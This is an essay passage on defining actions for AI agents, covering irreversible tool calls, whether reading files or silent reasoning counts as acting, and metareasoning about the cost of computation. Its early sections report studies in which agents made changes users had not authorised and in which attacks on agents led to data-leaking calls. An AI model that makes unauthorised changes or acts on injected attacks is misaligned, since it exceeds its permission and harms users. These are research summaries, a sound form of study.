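Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers real use on a far larger scale, with a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers' agents. The company's model Claude scored the risk of each call from 1 (no consequences if something went wrong) to 10 (possible substantial harm). Most calls scored low. About 8,000 calls, or 0.8 per cent, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Some 80 per cent of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one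 safeguard, and 73 per cent appeared to have a human involved in some way.

Claude produced all of these figures, and for privacy reasons the researchers couldn't inspect the underlying data by hand. They also couldn't tell whether a call was real or part of a test. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and a long coding session contributes many more calls than a single restaurant booking. The 0.8 per cent is therefore a share of calls and doesn't measure how likely a given agent is to do something irreversible during its task.

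The proportion is much higher if one counts tools instead of calls. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 tools into five classes, from R0, which needs no undoing, to R4, which cannot be undone. They put 115 tools, or 21.5 per cent, in R4. The two proportions may differ because agents use R4 tools less often than the others. The labels are drafts made with AI assistance. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, 75 stayed the same and 67 moved to a higher class. Some of the differences came from whether to count the possibility that an outsider had already seen the change, as when someone reads a message before it is deleted.

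Another approach is to count changes the user didn't authorise, rather than effects people care about. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, each with a list of authorised changes. It counts any other change as collateral damage, apart from a little bookkeeping. Eleven language models caused such damage in 15.2 per cent of 2,211 runs, and in 12.8 per cent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Much of this damage came from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked before changing anything. On the unambiguous tasks, 4.1 per cent of successful runs still included an unauthorised change.

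This avoids the dust problem without a theory of human values, because the user's request determines what counts. But somebody had to write out the permissions for each task, and few users would do that for a real request. The test also measures permission rather than harm, so an unrequested comment on a ticket counts even if everyone was glad to see it.

### A tool call that only reads a file

Reading is the most common thing these tools do. Waghmare and Sufi put 333 of their 536 tools, or 62.1 per cent, in R0, which includes tools that only read. Suppose an agent reads a file on the user's computer without changing it. Like the look-ups in the dentist example, this is an action under the boundary-based and computation-based definitions but not under the effects-based one. The computer may record when the agent last opened the file, but that record doesn't matter to most users.

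*Revisable by Design* (2026) supports the effects-based answer by separating what an agent knows from the state of the world. Reading a file changes only what the agent knows, and deleting the text from the agent's context always undoes that change. *Task Success Is Not Enough* used the same distinction, so its scoring program ignored reads.

Yet one of the riskiest groups of calls in Anthropic's sample was retrieving patients' medical records and displaying them to users. It scored 4.4 for risk on average, twice the 2.2 for trading cryptocurrency autonomously. A defender of the effects-based definition can split that call in two and say that retrieving the record isn't an action but displaying it is, because someone then learns about a patient's health. On this view, the risk came from the display, although an agent can't display a record it hasn't retrieved.

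Waghmare and Sufi's software takes account of this connection. After an agent has read data, the software assigns R4 to any later call that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed 29 recorded runs in which an attack on an agent had succeeded and they could identify the harmful call. Their software would have asked for approval before that call in all 29 runs, while a simple rule that asks before any write would have done so in 18. All 11 extra cases depended on treating web page visits as a possible way to leak data.

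A read can have consequences of its own. A read receipt tells the sender that someone has opened the message, and a laboratory test may use up the only sample. Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, used puzzles about time travel to test whether agents notice such consequences. In one puzzle, a dance can go ahead only if a golden dragon head was on the troupe's van. The agent may travel back once and load it, but it can't change anything it has already read about. If it first looks at a photo taken after the van left, there is a 70 per cent chance that the photo shows the head still in the hall, in which case the agent can no longer load it. Looking therefore reduces the chance of success from 100 to 30 per cent.

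Across 30 puzzles of this kind, Claude Sonnet 5.5 read the harmful record in 56 per cent of attempts and DeepSeek Flash in 4 per cent. When Zhang added a note to every record warning that reading it could make some changes impossible, Sonnet read the harmful record in 1 per cent of attempts. The model could evidently work out the consequence but often didn't consider it unprompted. The time-travel rule is artificial, but in that world looking at the photo can make the troupe lose its dance, so the effects-based definition should count looking as an action. An attainable-utility penalty would count it too, because the agent has lost the ability to do something. Excluding every read-only call in advance is therefore a mistake.

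The boundary-based answer can also depend on where the file is. If an agent rereads notes it keeps for itself, no request leaves the agent, just as none does when Codex updates its task plan.

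## Mental arithmetic: whether silent reasoning is something a person does

A teacher on a bus wonders how much 24 museum tickets would cost at 17 euros each. She multiplies 17 by 20 to get 340 and 17 by 4 to get 68, and adds them to get 408. She never tells anyone the figure.

Nothing she did reached her environment, so the effects-based and boundary-based counts are both zero. The computation-based count is one, or three if each line of working is a separate step. People would ordinarily say that she did something, since "working out the price of the tickets" would be a good answer if a friend asked what she had been doing.

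If she had used the calculator on her phone, the display would have changed what she knew, so using it could be an informative action by the reasoning of the 2021 definition. Doing the sum in her head leaves her with the same knowledge, but the effects-based definition excludes it because it changed only her, and the definition covers only changes in an agent's environment.

Philosophers of action start instead with what Harry Frankfurt described as their central problem, explaining the contrast "between what an agent does and what merely happens to him". Bianchi (2025), in *On Action and Integration*, points out that this combines two contrasts. Some things happen to a person, such as when a drop of acid burns their skin. Others happen inside a person who isn't doing them, such as when bone marrow makes blood cells. The teacher's multiplication took place inside her, so the question is whether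 she did it in the way she raises a hand or in the way her bone marrow makes blood cells, and the answer doesn't depend on whether anyone noticed.

### Reasons to count the sum as an action

Antonia Peacocke's *Mental Action* (2021) begins a list of mental actions with adding 67 and 78. For Peacocke, a mental action is an intentional action that a person performs mainly with the mind. A person acts intentionally when they have an idea of doing something in particular and use that idea to control what happens. Neither a tickle in the throat nor a song stuck in someone's head meets this description.

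The teacher's calculation meets it easily. She starts because she wants to know the price. If her thoughts drift to last year's trip, she can bring them back to 17 × 4. She has to keep 340 in mind while she works out 68, which takes some effort, and she can stop when the bus reaches her stop. She also knows, without observing herself or inferring it from evidence, that she is multiplying. Peacocke considers this kind of knowledge typical of intentional action.

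The teacher can also calculate badly. If she takes 17 × 4 to be 66, she arrives at 406. She may then notice that the answer has to end in 8, because 7 × 4 is 28, and go back. Bone marrow can go wrong too, but it isn't trying to do anything, whereas the teacher has failed at something she set out to do. Peacocke thinks people impose a standard of success on all their intentional actions in this way.

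Effort is weak evidence of an action, because a fever is exhausting but isn't an action, and an easy sum may take no noticeable effort. Being able to pause something is also weak evidence, because people can hold their breath for a while, but that doesn't make all their breathing deliberate. Correcting a mistake is better evidence, because it connects what happens in the teacher's head to what she is trying to do.

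Frankfurt called this connection "guidance". In one of his examples, a driver lets a car coast downhill without intervening because he is satisfied with its speed and direction. He is still guiding the car because he is ready to intervene if it goes wrong. Similarly, someone who knows their tables well may find that 340 just comes to mind, but they are guiding the sum if they would have noticed the error had 350 come to mind instead. Frankfurt was writing about bodily movements, and Peacocke remarks that he "simply defined mental action out of existence". But nothing in the idea of guidance seems to limit it to the body, and Peacocke applies it to thoughts too.

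Guidance also helps with a problem for causal theories of action, which Alfred Mele and others defend. On these theories, something is an intentional action if mental states such as intentions cause it. Peacocke objects with a case from Donald Davidson, in which a climber intends to drop his partner and the intention makes him so nervous that the rope slips from his hands. His intention caused what he intended, but he didn't drop his partner intentionally. Similarly, if the teacher's wish to find the answer flustered her so much that a random number came into her head, and it happened to be 408, she would have the right answer without having calculated it. Causal theorists reply that the intention has to cause the action in the right way, but Peacocke doubts that they can say what that way is. When the teacher does the sum in the ordinary way, it counts as an action on both the guidance and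 causal theories.

Bianchi reaches the same verdict without relying on intentions. Bianchi starts from John Hyman's theory that an action belongs to a whole person when it results from their cognitive and motor systems working together. Silent sums are a problem for this theory because they need not involve the motor system, and the idea of a completely paralysed patient who acts mentally is coherent.

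Bianchi's replacement test is whether the executive system coordinated the work. The executive system is a group of mental processes that hold information in mind, shut out distractions and activate the abilities a task requires. On the bus, these processes would keep 340 in mind, shut out the announcement of the next stop and call up the teacher's multiplication tables. Bianchi does not credit a person with work that does not involve the executive system, such as combining features into the image of a single object.

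This test is fairly broad, since Bianchi also uses it to count ducking a blow as the person's own action. *Mental actions*, a post on a philosophy blog, goes further and counts each component of mind-wandering as an action, partly because unconscious decisions redirect the person's attention. It doesn't count the whole episode as an action, since the episode normally has no overall goal. On this view, the teacher was already acting while she looked out of the window and thought about nothing in particular, so calling her sum an action would hardly distinguish it from the daydream before it.

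### What Strawson thinks comes by itself

Galen Strawson accepts that people act in their minds, but thinks they do it much less than they suppose. In *Mental ballistics* (2003), he argues that someone can set their mind to a problem, concentrate and keep paying attention, but after that they are "waiting for content to come to mind". He thinks most thinking is ballistic in the sense that, like a thrown ball, it follows a course that the person who started it no longer controls.

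Seli (2017), in *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity*, opposes this view but illustrates it well with a division. Someone dividing 1216 by 8 starts the calculation, and the thought that they should divide 12 by 8 comes to them. With a little more effort, 1 with a remainder of 4 comes to them, and so on until they have 152. In the same way, the teacher sets her mind to 17 × 4 and 68 comes to her. She didn't choose 68 over 67, and choosing a figure would not have helped her.

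Even so, Strawson's view implies that the teacher acted each time she applied her mind, though arriving at 340, 68 or 408 was not a further action. It therefore doesn't support the effects-based count of zero. Christopher Peacocke, whom Seli contrasts with Strawson, counts trying, calculating, judging and deciding as actions, whereas Strawson would count only trying.

Part of Strawson's case rests on what thinking feels like. When he sets himself a problem, he feels he is waiting for an answer, not producing one. Seli replies that a person's beliefs about agency may change how much agency they feel, so the feeling can't independently support the beliefs. Seli cites a 2014 experiment in which Lynn and colleagues had people read essays against free will. People normally perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they are, and this tendency was weaker in those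 who had read the essays.

The experiment used physical actions, so it shows at most that Strawson's beliefs could have shaped his experience of thinking. People who feel as though they produce all their own thoughts may likewise feel that way because they believe they do.

Strawson's other argument, about control, is that a person can make a thought occur "only by doing something else", such as concentrating. Seli considers this too strict a test for an action, and thinks that even the mental actions Strawson accepts would fail it. Many bodily actions would fail it too. An archer cannot control an arrow once it has left the bow, but hitting the target is still something the archer does. Requiring the teacher to know the result in advance would be equally unreasonable, because then she would not need to calculate it. The philosophy index PhilPapers lists a similar reply from 2005, in which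 Buckareff argued that Strawson's account is too restrictive.

However, Kearl (2023) mentions the suspicion that people have no more control over their mental behaviour than over their digestion. Digestion also begins with a deliberate act, swallowing, but nobody would call the digestion itself an action. So the teacher having started the sum isn't enough to make the reasoning that followed an action.

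The multiplication is unlike digestion because she keeps intervening. Between 340 and 408 she chooses the next step, keeps the figures she needs in mind and can go back if one looks wrong. Strawson's description fits her recall that 7 × 4 is 28, which takes a fraction of a second and gives her nothing to adjust, but it fits the whole multiplication much less well.

### Managing a mind and settling a question

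Suppose somebody offers the teacher a thousand euros to believe that 17 × 24 is 400. She would raise her arm for the money, but she couldn't adopt this belief for any sum. Hieronymi argues in *Controlling Attitudes* (2004) that believing at will is impossible, not just difficult for people with weak wills. On Hieronymi's account, a belief embodies a person's answer to a question. The money gives the teacher a reason to want the belief, but it has no bearing on what 17 × 24 is.

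People nevertheless have two kinds of agency over their beliefs. *An Anscombean account of doxastic agency* gives Hieronymi's names for them, "managerial" and "evaluative" control. People exercise managerial control when they act on their own minds much as they act on other objects. The teacher does this when she moves to a quieter seat, takes out a pencil or makes a note to check the sum in the morning. She exercises evaluative control by answering the question. Once she has settled for herself that the tickets cost 408 euros, she believes it without having to do anything more. Hieronymi writes that this kind of control also "deserves to be thought of as a form of agency".

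Strawson and Hieronymi agree that the teacher can't simply choose her answer. Strawson concludes that the answer comes to her, although he insists that it is still fully her own thought. Hieronymi holds that the teacher herself gives the answer. This view is closer to how people treat each other's beliefs. A colleague who asks the teacher why she thinks the tickets cost 408 euros wants her reasons, whereas a doctor who asks why she has a tickle in her throat wants to know the cause.

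### Calculating, remembering, concluding and deciding

The teacher's bus journey could include more than a sum. She has a budget of 400 euros, so she concludes that the trip costs too much. A guide at the museum gave her a discount last year, and she tries to remember the guide's name. It doesn't come to her, and she decides to drop the trip. Applied to her case, the three views come out roughly as follows:

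| What the teacher does | Peacocke | Strawson | Hieronymi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies 17 by 24 | An action | She acts each time she applies her mind, but the results arrive by themselves | She manages the steps and settles what they come to |
| Tries to remember the name | An action | The trying is an action, but the name's arrival would not be | She manages her memory |
| Concludes that the trip costs too much | Can be an action | Not an action | She settles a question, but can't believe at will |
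| Decides to drop the trip | Can be an action | Not an action | She settles a question, but can't intend at will |

Seli reports that Mele distinguishes trying to do something from trying to bring it about that one does it. To recall what he had for dinner on a particular day, Mele asks himself what else he did that day and hopes the dinner will come back to him. The distinction also fits the teacher's attempt to remember the guide's name. She might deliberately picture the guide's face or run through the alphabet, but the name may not come, or it may come an hour later, after she has stopped trying.

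Multiplication is more dependable than recalling a name. If the teacher gets each step right, she has the answer and can check it, but no series of steps guarantees that she will remember a name. Peacocke's list of possible mental actions includes recalling one's last birthday party, which is easier to count as an action because a person can move through a long memory bit by bit. A name usually comes all at once, so the person has no process to guide.

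The teacher has even less choice about what she concludes. Once she knows that the tickets cost 408 euros and her budget is 400, she can't conclude that the trip is affordable. Peacocke reports that many philosophers think people have limited control over their judgements because they hold those judgements to a standard of truth. Some of these philosophers therefore treat judging as close to an intentional action, but not quite one. Peacocke and others think that judging can be an action.

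A calculation takes time, so the teacher can stop it halfway, but she is never halfway through concluding that the trip costs too much. It is harder to find anything for her to guide in drawing this conclusion than in the other three cases, even though the conclusion is plainly hers.

Philosophers disagree most sharply about deciding. Mele calls decisions "momentary actions of intention formation" and thinks that people make them directly, rather than by doing something else. Strawson thinks that once someone has set their mind to the problem of what to do, the rest is "just a waiting for content to occur".

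Each description suits some decisions. If the teacher can afford the trip and has no reason to prefer Tuesday to Thursday, an answer might never come to her, so she has to pick a day, which looks like an action. But if she has only 400 euros and no hope of more, deciding to drop the trip is hardly different from concluding that it can't happen.

Hieronymi argues that "you can no more intend at will than believe at will". Gregory Kavka's 1983 puzzle makes this easier to accept. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. You don't have to drink it, and you will have the money before the afternoon. It seems very hard to form the intention, because you know that by then you will have no reason to drink. The money is a reason to intend to drink but not a reason to drink. This limits which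 intentions a person can form, but it doesn't show that picking Tuesday is something that merely happens to the teacher.

"Reasoning" can refer to any of this, so asking whether it is an action may not have a single answer. The multiplication is an action because the teacher guides it through several steps. The same argument doesn't apply to the conclusion she draws from the result, because she reaches it in an instant and couldn't have reached a different one.

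### Whether anyone else may judge it

A person can act without giving anyone else a claim to judge what she did. When the teacher multiplied 17 by 24 on the bus, that was an action, but it was nobody else's business. Anyone who could read her mind could truthfully say that her answer of 406 was wrong, but they would have no grounds to complain about her.

Suppose instead that the money for the tickets disappears, and the teacher silently concludes that a particular pupil took it, with no evidence except his accent. She tells no one and treats him as she did before. On Strawson's view, her conclusion wasn't an action. But if the pupil found out, he could reasonably feel that she had wronged him, and saying that the thought had just come to her would be a poor defence.

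According to Peacocke, several philosophers classify reasoning as a mental action because they hope to explain how norms can apply to it. If people are responsible for what they do, and reasoning is something they do, it makes sense to criticise them for reasoning badly. Peacocke finds this explanation attractive but says that nobody has yet worked it out in full. Mark Richard suggested in 2019 that reasoning isn't a mental action but that people can still be responsible for it.

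Hieronymi (2013), in *Reflection and Responsibility*, gives a reason to side with Richard on responsibility, whatever one thinks about action. Hieronymi rejects as badly confused the common view that people are responsible for themselves because they can reflect on their thoughts and make sure these are as they want them to be. The mistake, on her account, is to model responsibility on the control people have over ordinary objects. The teacher can't drop her suspicion of the pupil the way she could put down a bag, but she is answerable for it because it is her view of what he did.

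A person can be answerable for a thought without everyone having a right to inspect it. Other people usually gain that right when the reasoning affects them or when the person has agreed to do it properly. If the teacher collects 406 euros for the trip, she will be two euros short, and whoever has to make up the difference can ask how she got her figure. In a mathematics exam, the examiner can ask to see her working and may deduct marks for a bad method that happened to give the right answer, even though the mistake harmed nobody.

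The effects-based definition is therefore a reasonable first guide to when other people have grounds to check someone's reasoning, and it does better on that question than on whether the teacher did anything. But it would miss the exam case if the method were bad and the answer right, and the pupil's case as long as the teacher kept her suspicion to herself.

### Agency in people and in AI systems

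*Agency in Humans and AI*, a 2025 working paper by the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton (updated July 2026), compares human and artificial agents. Parts of it bear on the teacher's sum, though the paper isn't about mental action as such.

Chai and Railton describe agency as a capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents. They treat it as varying by degree along several dimensions, including the capacity to have goals and to direct internal resources, such as energy and "cogitation", towards them. On this view, the teacher's thinking is a resource she uses to find out the price. That doesn't settle whether using it is an action, since people also use energy when they shiver, and shivering isn't an action.

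They also discuss older AI systems that recognise handwritten digits or identify protein structures. They write that people don't usually consider these systems agents, because the systems "take no actions other than performing prediction and categorization". Read literally, this means that predicting is an action, but not the kind that makes a system an agent. Under the stricter 2021 definition, unreported classification isn't an action at all.

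In another passage, Chai and Railton write that inquiry is a form of agency. Their argument is about acting in the world, where an agent can learn from an outcome it didn't expect. The teacher was also trying to find something out, but she checked her figure only in her head. She could still have surprised herself, since she would have discovered that 406 was wrong by comparing its last digit with the 8 she expected. Chai and Railton's point about learning from failed expectations might therefore extend to silent reasoning, though they don't take it that far.

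Chai and Railton expect that for now either the producer or the user of an AI system will have to answer for its behaviour. They think it may make sense to hold AI agents themselves accountable as the agents become more autonomous, for example by restricting the agents' access to resources. They have in mind what such agents do in the world, such as when a self-driving car causes an accident after passing every safety test.

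But they call for measures that cover "the reliability of the processes that lead to the outcome" as well as the results. Similarly, an examiner can mark a student's working as well as the answer without first deciding whether long multiplication is an action.

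## Computation treated as a choice with a cost

The teacher on the bus didn't have to do her sum. She could have waited until she had a calculator or asked the museum for a quote. Whether the sum was worth doing depended on what she needed the figure for and what else she could have done with the time. An AI agent has a similar choice whenever it can act now or keep computing.

Around 1990, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a theory of how an agent should choose its computations. Their theory of metareasoning, or reasoning about reasoning, treats computations as actions the agent can choose, alongside its external actions. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the basic idea to 1968, when Matheson and I. J. Good independently proposed that a program should choose its computations by how much they are likely to improve its decision. Good was thinking of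 chess, where no program can examine every line of play.

### What a computation is worth

Suppose an agent would take action a if it stopped computing now. If it first runs a computation c, the result may change its estimates, and it will then take whichever action looks best, a′. This may well be the same as a. The agent can't know the result in advance, so it has to average over the possible results, weighting each by its probability. It also loses time. The value of the computation is therefore

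V(c) = E[U(a′)] − U(a) − T(c)

Here U(a) is the expected utility of the action the agent now prefers, E[U(a′)] is the average expected utility of the action it would choose after computing, and T(c) is the utility lost to the delay. If V(c) is positive, the computation is worth running before the agent acts.

Say a self-driving taxi can take either of two routes. The main road takes 40 minutes. The coast road takes 25 minutes if a tidal causeway is dry, but 60 if the causeway is under water and the taxi has to turn back. The taxi has the tide tables in its memory but hasn't worked out what they imply for this trip, so it gives each possibility a probability of one half. Its utility is minus the number of minutes until the passenger arrives.

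With these probabilities the coast road takes 42.5 minutes on average, so without the calculation the taxi would take the main road. If it did the calculation first, it would take the coast road when the causeway was dry and the main road otherwise, which averages 32.5 minutes. The calculation saves 7.5 minutes of driving on average, so the taxi should do it if the calculation takes 3 minutes, but set off at once if it takes 10. The table adds a case in which the taxi is already fairly sure that the causeway is dry.

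| Chance that the causeway is dry | Best route without calculating | Average drive after calculating | Value if calculating takes 3 minutes | Value if it takes 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Main road, 40 minutes | 32.5 minutes | +4.5 | −2.5 |
| 90% | Coast road, 28.5 minutes | 26.5 minutes | −1 | −8 |

In the second row even the quick calculation isn't worth doing, because it would change the taxi's route only one time in ten. Liu (1999), summarising Russell and Wefald's book *Do the Right Thing*, says an agent shouldn't compute when the time lost outweighs the gain or when the result can't make a difference. If the main road took only 20 minutes, the taxi would use it at any tide, so the calculation would be useless even if it took a second.

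The value of a computation also differs from the amount of information it gives. Suppose a taxi can take either of two roads whose travel times differ by one second, and each is equally likely to be faster. Working out which is faster would remove all uncertainty about the best route but save only half a second on average. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) shows that an agent that always chooses the most informative computation can get an arbitrarily small fraction of the value it could have had.

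### Several computations in a row

The formula assumes that the agent will act as soon as it has the result, which can make the agent stop computing too early. Suppose the taxi has to do two calculations of 1.5 minutes each, one to find when it will reach the causeway and one to find when the tide will cover it. Neither result alone would change the taxi's route. Each calculation by itself therefore has a value of −1.5 minutes, and the taxi sets off along the main road, even though the two together are worth 4.5 minutes.

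Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, call the single-step assumption "untenable in general", but they still built a program on it for the board game Othello. The program soundly beat a standard search method that scored positions the same way, and it examined significantly fewer positions.

Hay and colleagues gave the problem a fuller form as a Markov decision process, a standard model of making choices one after another. The agent's state is the list of results it has computed so far, which fixes what it should believe. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes the states directly as beliefs. In each state the agent can either run another computation, which costs a fixed amount c, or stop. When it stops, it takes the external action that looks best and receives that action's expected utility. If it runs N computations altogether,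 its expected total is

E[−cN + the expected utility of the best action when it stops]

The taxi now compares whole plans, such as "do both calculations, then choose", so it no longer gives up because one calculation alone is useless. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever an agent following the single-step rule would compute, an agent following the best plan would too, so the single-step rule errs only by stopping too soon.

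They also prove that the best plan runs, on average, no more computations than the value of knowing everything relevant divided by the cost of one computation. For the taxi, certainty about the tide is worth 7.5 minutes and each calculation costs 1.5 minutes, so it should do at most five on average. The number can be much higher on a particular occasion. In one example, an agent runs simulations to find out whether an option usually succeeds or usually fails, and it should continue as long as successes and failures stay nearly level. They could stay that way for any length of time, though longer runs are less likely.

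### The regress objection

To use the formula, the taxi has to estimate how likely the causeway is to be dry, how long the calculation would take and how much driving it might save. Making these estimates also takes computation, which keeps the passenger waiting longer.

*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) states the objection formally. Suppose finding the plan π with the highest utility U(π) would take too long. The agent might instead look for the plan with the highest U(π) − C(π), where C(π) is the cost of evaluating π. But this is also a search for the highest-scoring plan, and the formula leaves out the cost of that search. Including it creates a further search with its own cost, and so on without end. Each new problem is also typically harder than the one before.

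Thorstad (2022) gives a more familiar example in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*. Someone deciding how much to save for retirement could first choose a method for deciding, such as making a spreadsheet or following a rule of thumb. They could also think about how to choose between those methods, and there is no obvious level at which they have to stop.

Jon Elster answered that at some level a person should settle for something good enough and act. Thorstad replies that a person then has to decide what counts as good enough and in what order to look at the options, and people often deliberate about those things too.

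Ortega and colleagues avoid the regress by supposing that the agent never weighs how much computation its planning uses. It keeps improving its plan until something interrupts it, then uses the best plan it has. An outside observer could describe the result as a trade-off between the quality of the plan and the computation needed to find it, but the agent doesn't calculate that trade-off. This account fits a chess program that runs out of time quite well. It is less helpful for the taxi, which has to decide when to leave because nothing interrupts it.

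*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, by Russell and Devika Subramanian, moves the choice from the agent to its designer, who looks for the program that does best, out of all those a given machine can run, over the situations it will meet. Russell (2017) explains in *Defining Intelligence* that a finite machine can run only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must be the best. That program might contain a simple rule such as "calculate the tide if it will take less than five minutes", and the taxi would follow it without considering whether the rule was worth following. Finding this program may be extremely hard, but the designer can do it before any passenger is waiting, and the effort is spread over every later trip.

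Thorstad would separately judge an action, the deliberation behind it, and the choice of how to deliberate, each by how well it does compared with the alternatives. So the taxi's rule can be good even if the taxi never deliberated about it, and a sensible choice of method can lead to a bad action. For example, when told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs $1 more than the ball, many intelligent people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. Thorstad thinks their answer is irrational, but that trusting a quick method that usually works may have been quite rational.

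These replies show that the agent can think a sensible amount, though they don't give it a way to work out the ideal amount. The regress is more awkward for anyone counting actions, because if every computation is an action, so is the computation that selects it. A list of the taxi's actions would then have to include its estimate of whether the tide was worth calculating.

### How much language-model agents think

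At every turn, an agent built on a language model can reason or call a tool. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, call this choice the reasoning-action dilemma. They analysed 4,018 runs by agents using 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents repair real software. Another language model scored each run from 0 to 10 for how far the agent relied on its own predictions instead of trying something and looking at the result. The scoring model was not given the outcome of the repair.

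Models with higher overthinking scores repaired less, and models trained to reason at length had overthinking scores nearly three times as high as the others. Overthinking may have caused the failures, but this correlation doesn't show that it did, since a model that is bad at using tools might both avoid them and fail. In theory, computing can only do harm through its cost, because, as Tuisov points out, the agent can ignore the result and do what it would have done anyway. But a language model's reasoning stays in the text it reads at the next turn, and Cuadron and colleagues suggest that this can distort how the model interprets what its tools return.

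They also measured what extra thinking costs. OpenAI's o1, now a very old model, solved 21.0 per cent of the problems at low reasoning effort for $400, and 29.1 per cent at high effort for $1,400. When the researchers ran it twice at low effort and kept the attempt with the lower overthinking score, it solved 27.3 per cent for $800. Compared with a single low-effort run, each extra percentage point cost about $63 with a second attempt and about $123 with high effort. Whether either price is too high depends on what a repair is worth to the person paying.

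Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, worry about the opposite mistake, where agents look up things they could have worked out. They treat reasoning and external tools as a single set of options, and argue that an agent should use an external tool only if it can't complete the task reliably by reasoning. This rule is too strict by the value-of-computation formula. If looking up the tide takes a second and calculating it takes three minutes, the taxi should look it up. But their main concern is that agents that delegate too much won't get better at reasoning, which a formula for a single decision doesn't include.

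In *When Should Agents Think?* (October 2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues describe a way to train agents to choose at each turn between reasoning first and acting directly. They start with successful runs. From the second turn onward, they delete one stretch of reasoning at a time and measure how much less likely the model becomes to take the same actions, both at that turn and later. They keep the deletion if the likelihood hardly falls for any of these actions. They train the model on the shortened runs, then use reinforcement learning to reward success while teaching it to end its reasoning early where it can.

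Compared with ordinary training of the same kind, this method reduced reasoning by 32.3 per cent on a set of science tasks, 80.2 per cent on web shopping, 46.4 per cent on using apps and 62.0 per cent on research questions, with about the same success. It resembles Russell and Subramanian's reply to the regress, because most of the work of deciding when to think happens in training. The method checks whether reasoning changes what the agent does, which is part of the value-of-computation formula, but it doesn't measure how much the change is worth. Reasoning that prevents a disaster could therefore pass the same test as reasoning that slightly improves the wording of a search.

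*How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of agents' output is unnecessary. Customers usually pay for output by the token, a fragment of text. The researchers ran six models on customer service, software and general tool-use tasks, and had a language model mark text that added nothing useful, such as repeated plans, repeated look-ups and padding. It also marked detours that looked reasonable at the time but turned out to be unnecessary. Altogether, it marked roughly 18 per cent of the output.

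To test these judgements, they deleted repetition and padding from the reasoning of one model, Kimi-K3, while it was working, and let it choose its next step from what remained:

| Reasoning deleted | Software problems solved | General tool-use tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 65.0% |
| Repetition and padding (41% and 46% of the reasoning) | 89.5% | 62.3% |
| All of it | 73.0% | 56.0% |

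The experiment saved little computation because the model had already written the deleted text, but it shows that much of the agent's reasoning was unnecessary. The judge was sometimes wrong. In a separate test, deleting the text it had marked in the first turn of the tool-use tasks reduced success from 75.3 to 65.6 per cent.

Zeng and colleagues also ran Kimi-K3 on the same tasks at four levels of effort. Moving from no reasoning to low effort slightly improved its success rate and used 1.48 million fewer tokens, because the model wrote much less in its replies and tool calls. Moving from low to high effort used 0.99 million more tokens and raised the success rate from 69.7 to 78.4 per cent. The highest setting used another 0.80 million tokens with no measurable improvement.

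Even between low and high effort, 69 per cent of the extra tokens went on tasks whose outcome stayed the same. Using those tokens wasn't necessarily a mistake. Half the time, the taxi's calculation shows that the causeway is under water, and the taxi takes the main road as it would have done anyway. The taxi was still right to spend three minutes on the calculation, because it couldn't know the result beforehand. Zeng and colleagues allow for this by counting detours separately from waste that the agent could have avoided at the time.

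### Whether the cost of thinking is an effect

The theory's use of the word "action" doesn't count against the effects-based definition, because in metareasoning an action is any option the agent can choose. Greenwald and Zilberstein (2003), in *Resource-bounded and Time-critical Reasoning*, distinguish physical actions, which change the world directly, from "inferential" ones, which affect the outcome only indirectly. Tuisov goes further and limits the theory to computations that matter only through the final decision and the resources they use. Someone who prefers the effects-based definition can accept all of this and call the options "computations".

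The resources an agent uses are harder to dismiss. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a cheaper electricity tariff. The agent reasons for an hour without searching for anything, reaches no conclusion and adds 12 euros to the user's bill. The boundary-based count of actions is zero, because the agent sent nothing out. But the charge is a perceivable and consequential outcome, because the user can see it and would rather have the money. The effects-based list is therefore longer than the boundary-based one, which is unusual.

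A defender can reply that the charge is for running the machine, regardless of what the agent was thinking. An hour of gibberish would have cost the same. Hay and colleagues make a related point that the computation a simulation takes usually doesn't depend on how good or bad the simulated action is. Simulating a drive into the sea takes the taxi as much computation as simulating a drive along the main road. The experiment with Kimi-K3 also supports the reply. The agent's success depended on which reasoning the researchers deleted, but a customer pays the same rate for useful and useless tokens.

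The value-of-computation formula also separates a computation's conclusion from the resources it uses. The taxi's conclusion about the tide can affect only its choice of route, and the formula subtracts a penalty for the time spent, whatever the taxi concludes. Likewise, the user was charged 12 euros for running the computation, not for its conclusion that one tariff is cheaper than another. So the reply is right that the charge gives no reason to list each thought as an action.

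However, the reply doesn't remove the charge from the list altogether. A taxi burns fuel whether or not its driver has a good reason for a detour, and the passenger can still complain that the driver ran up the fare. What the agent thinks also affects how long it thinks, because a model that finds a mistake in its reasoning may start again. If the agent could have stopped after a minute, it is reasonable to list "spent 12 euros of the user's money on reasoning" as one action, without listing anything it thought during the hour. If the user set the effort to maximum and the agent couldn't change it, the spending looks more like the user's choice.

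Delay needs different treatment from money and electricity. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, an agent produces a "null action" while it is still thinking, and its environment keeps changing. If the taxi thinks for ten minutes, the passenger arrives as late as if the taxi had stood idle for that time, so the lateness comes from not driving. The 2021 definition would therefore miss this delay, as it misses the mortgage agent's silence. An idle taxi would, however, have used less money and electricity.

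Most reasoning costs very little, so a list of actions defined by their effects would seldom need to include it. The total cost can still matter when a company runs an agent millions of times, even if no single user would notice their share on a bill.

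## Language-model agents whose thoughts are listed as actions

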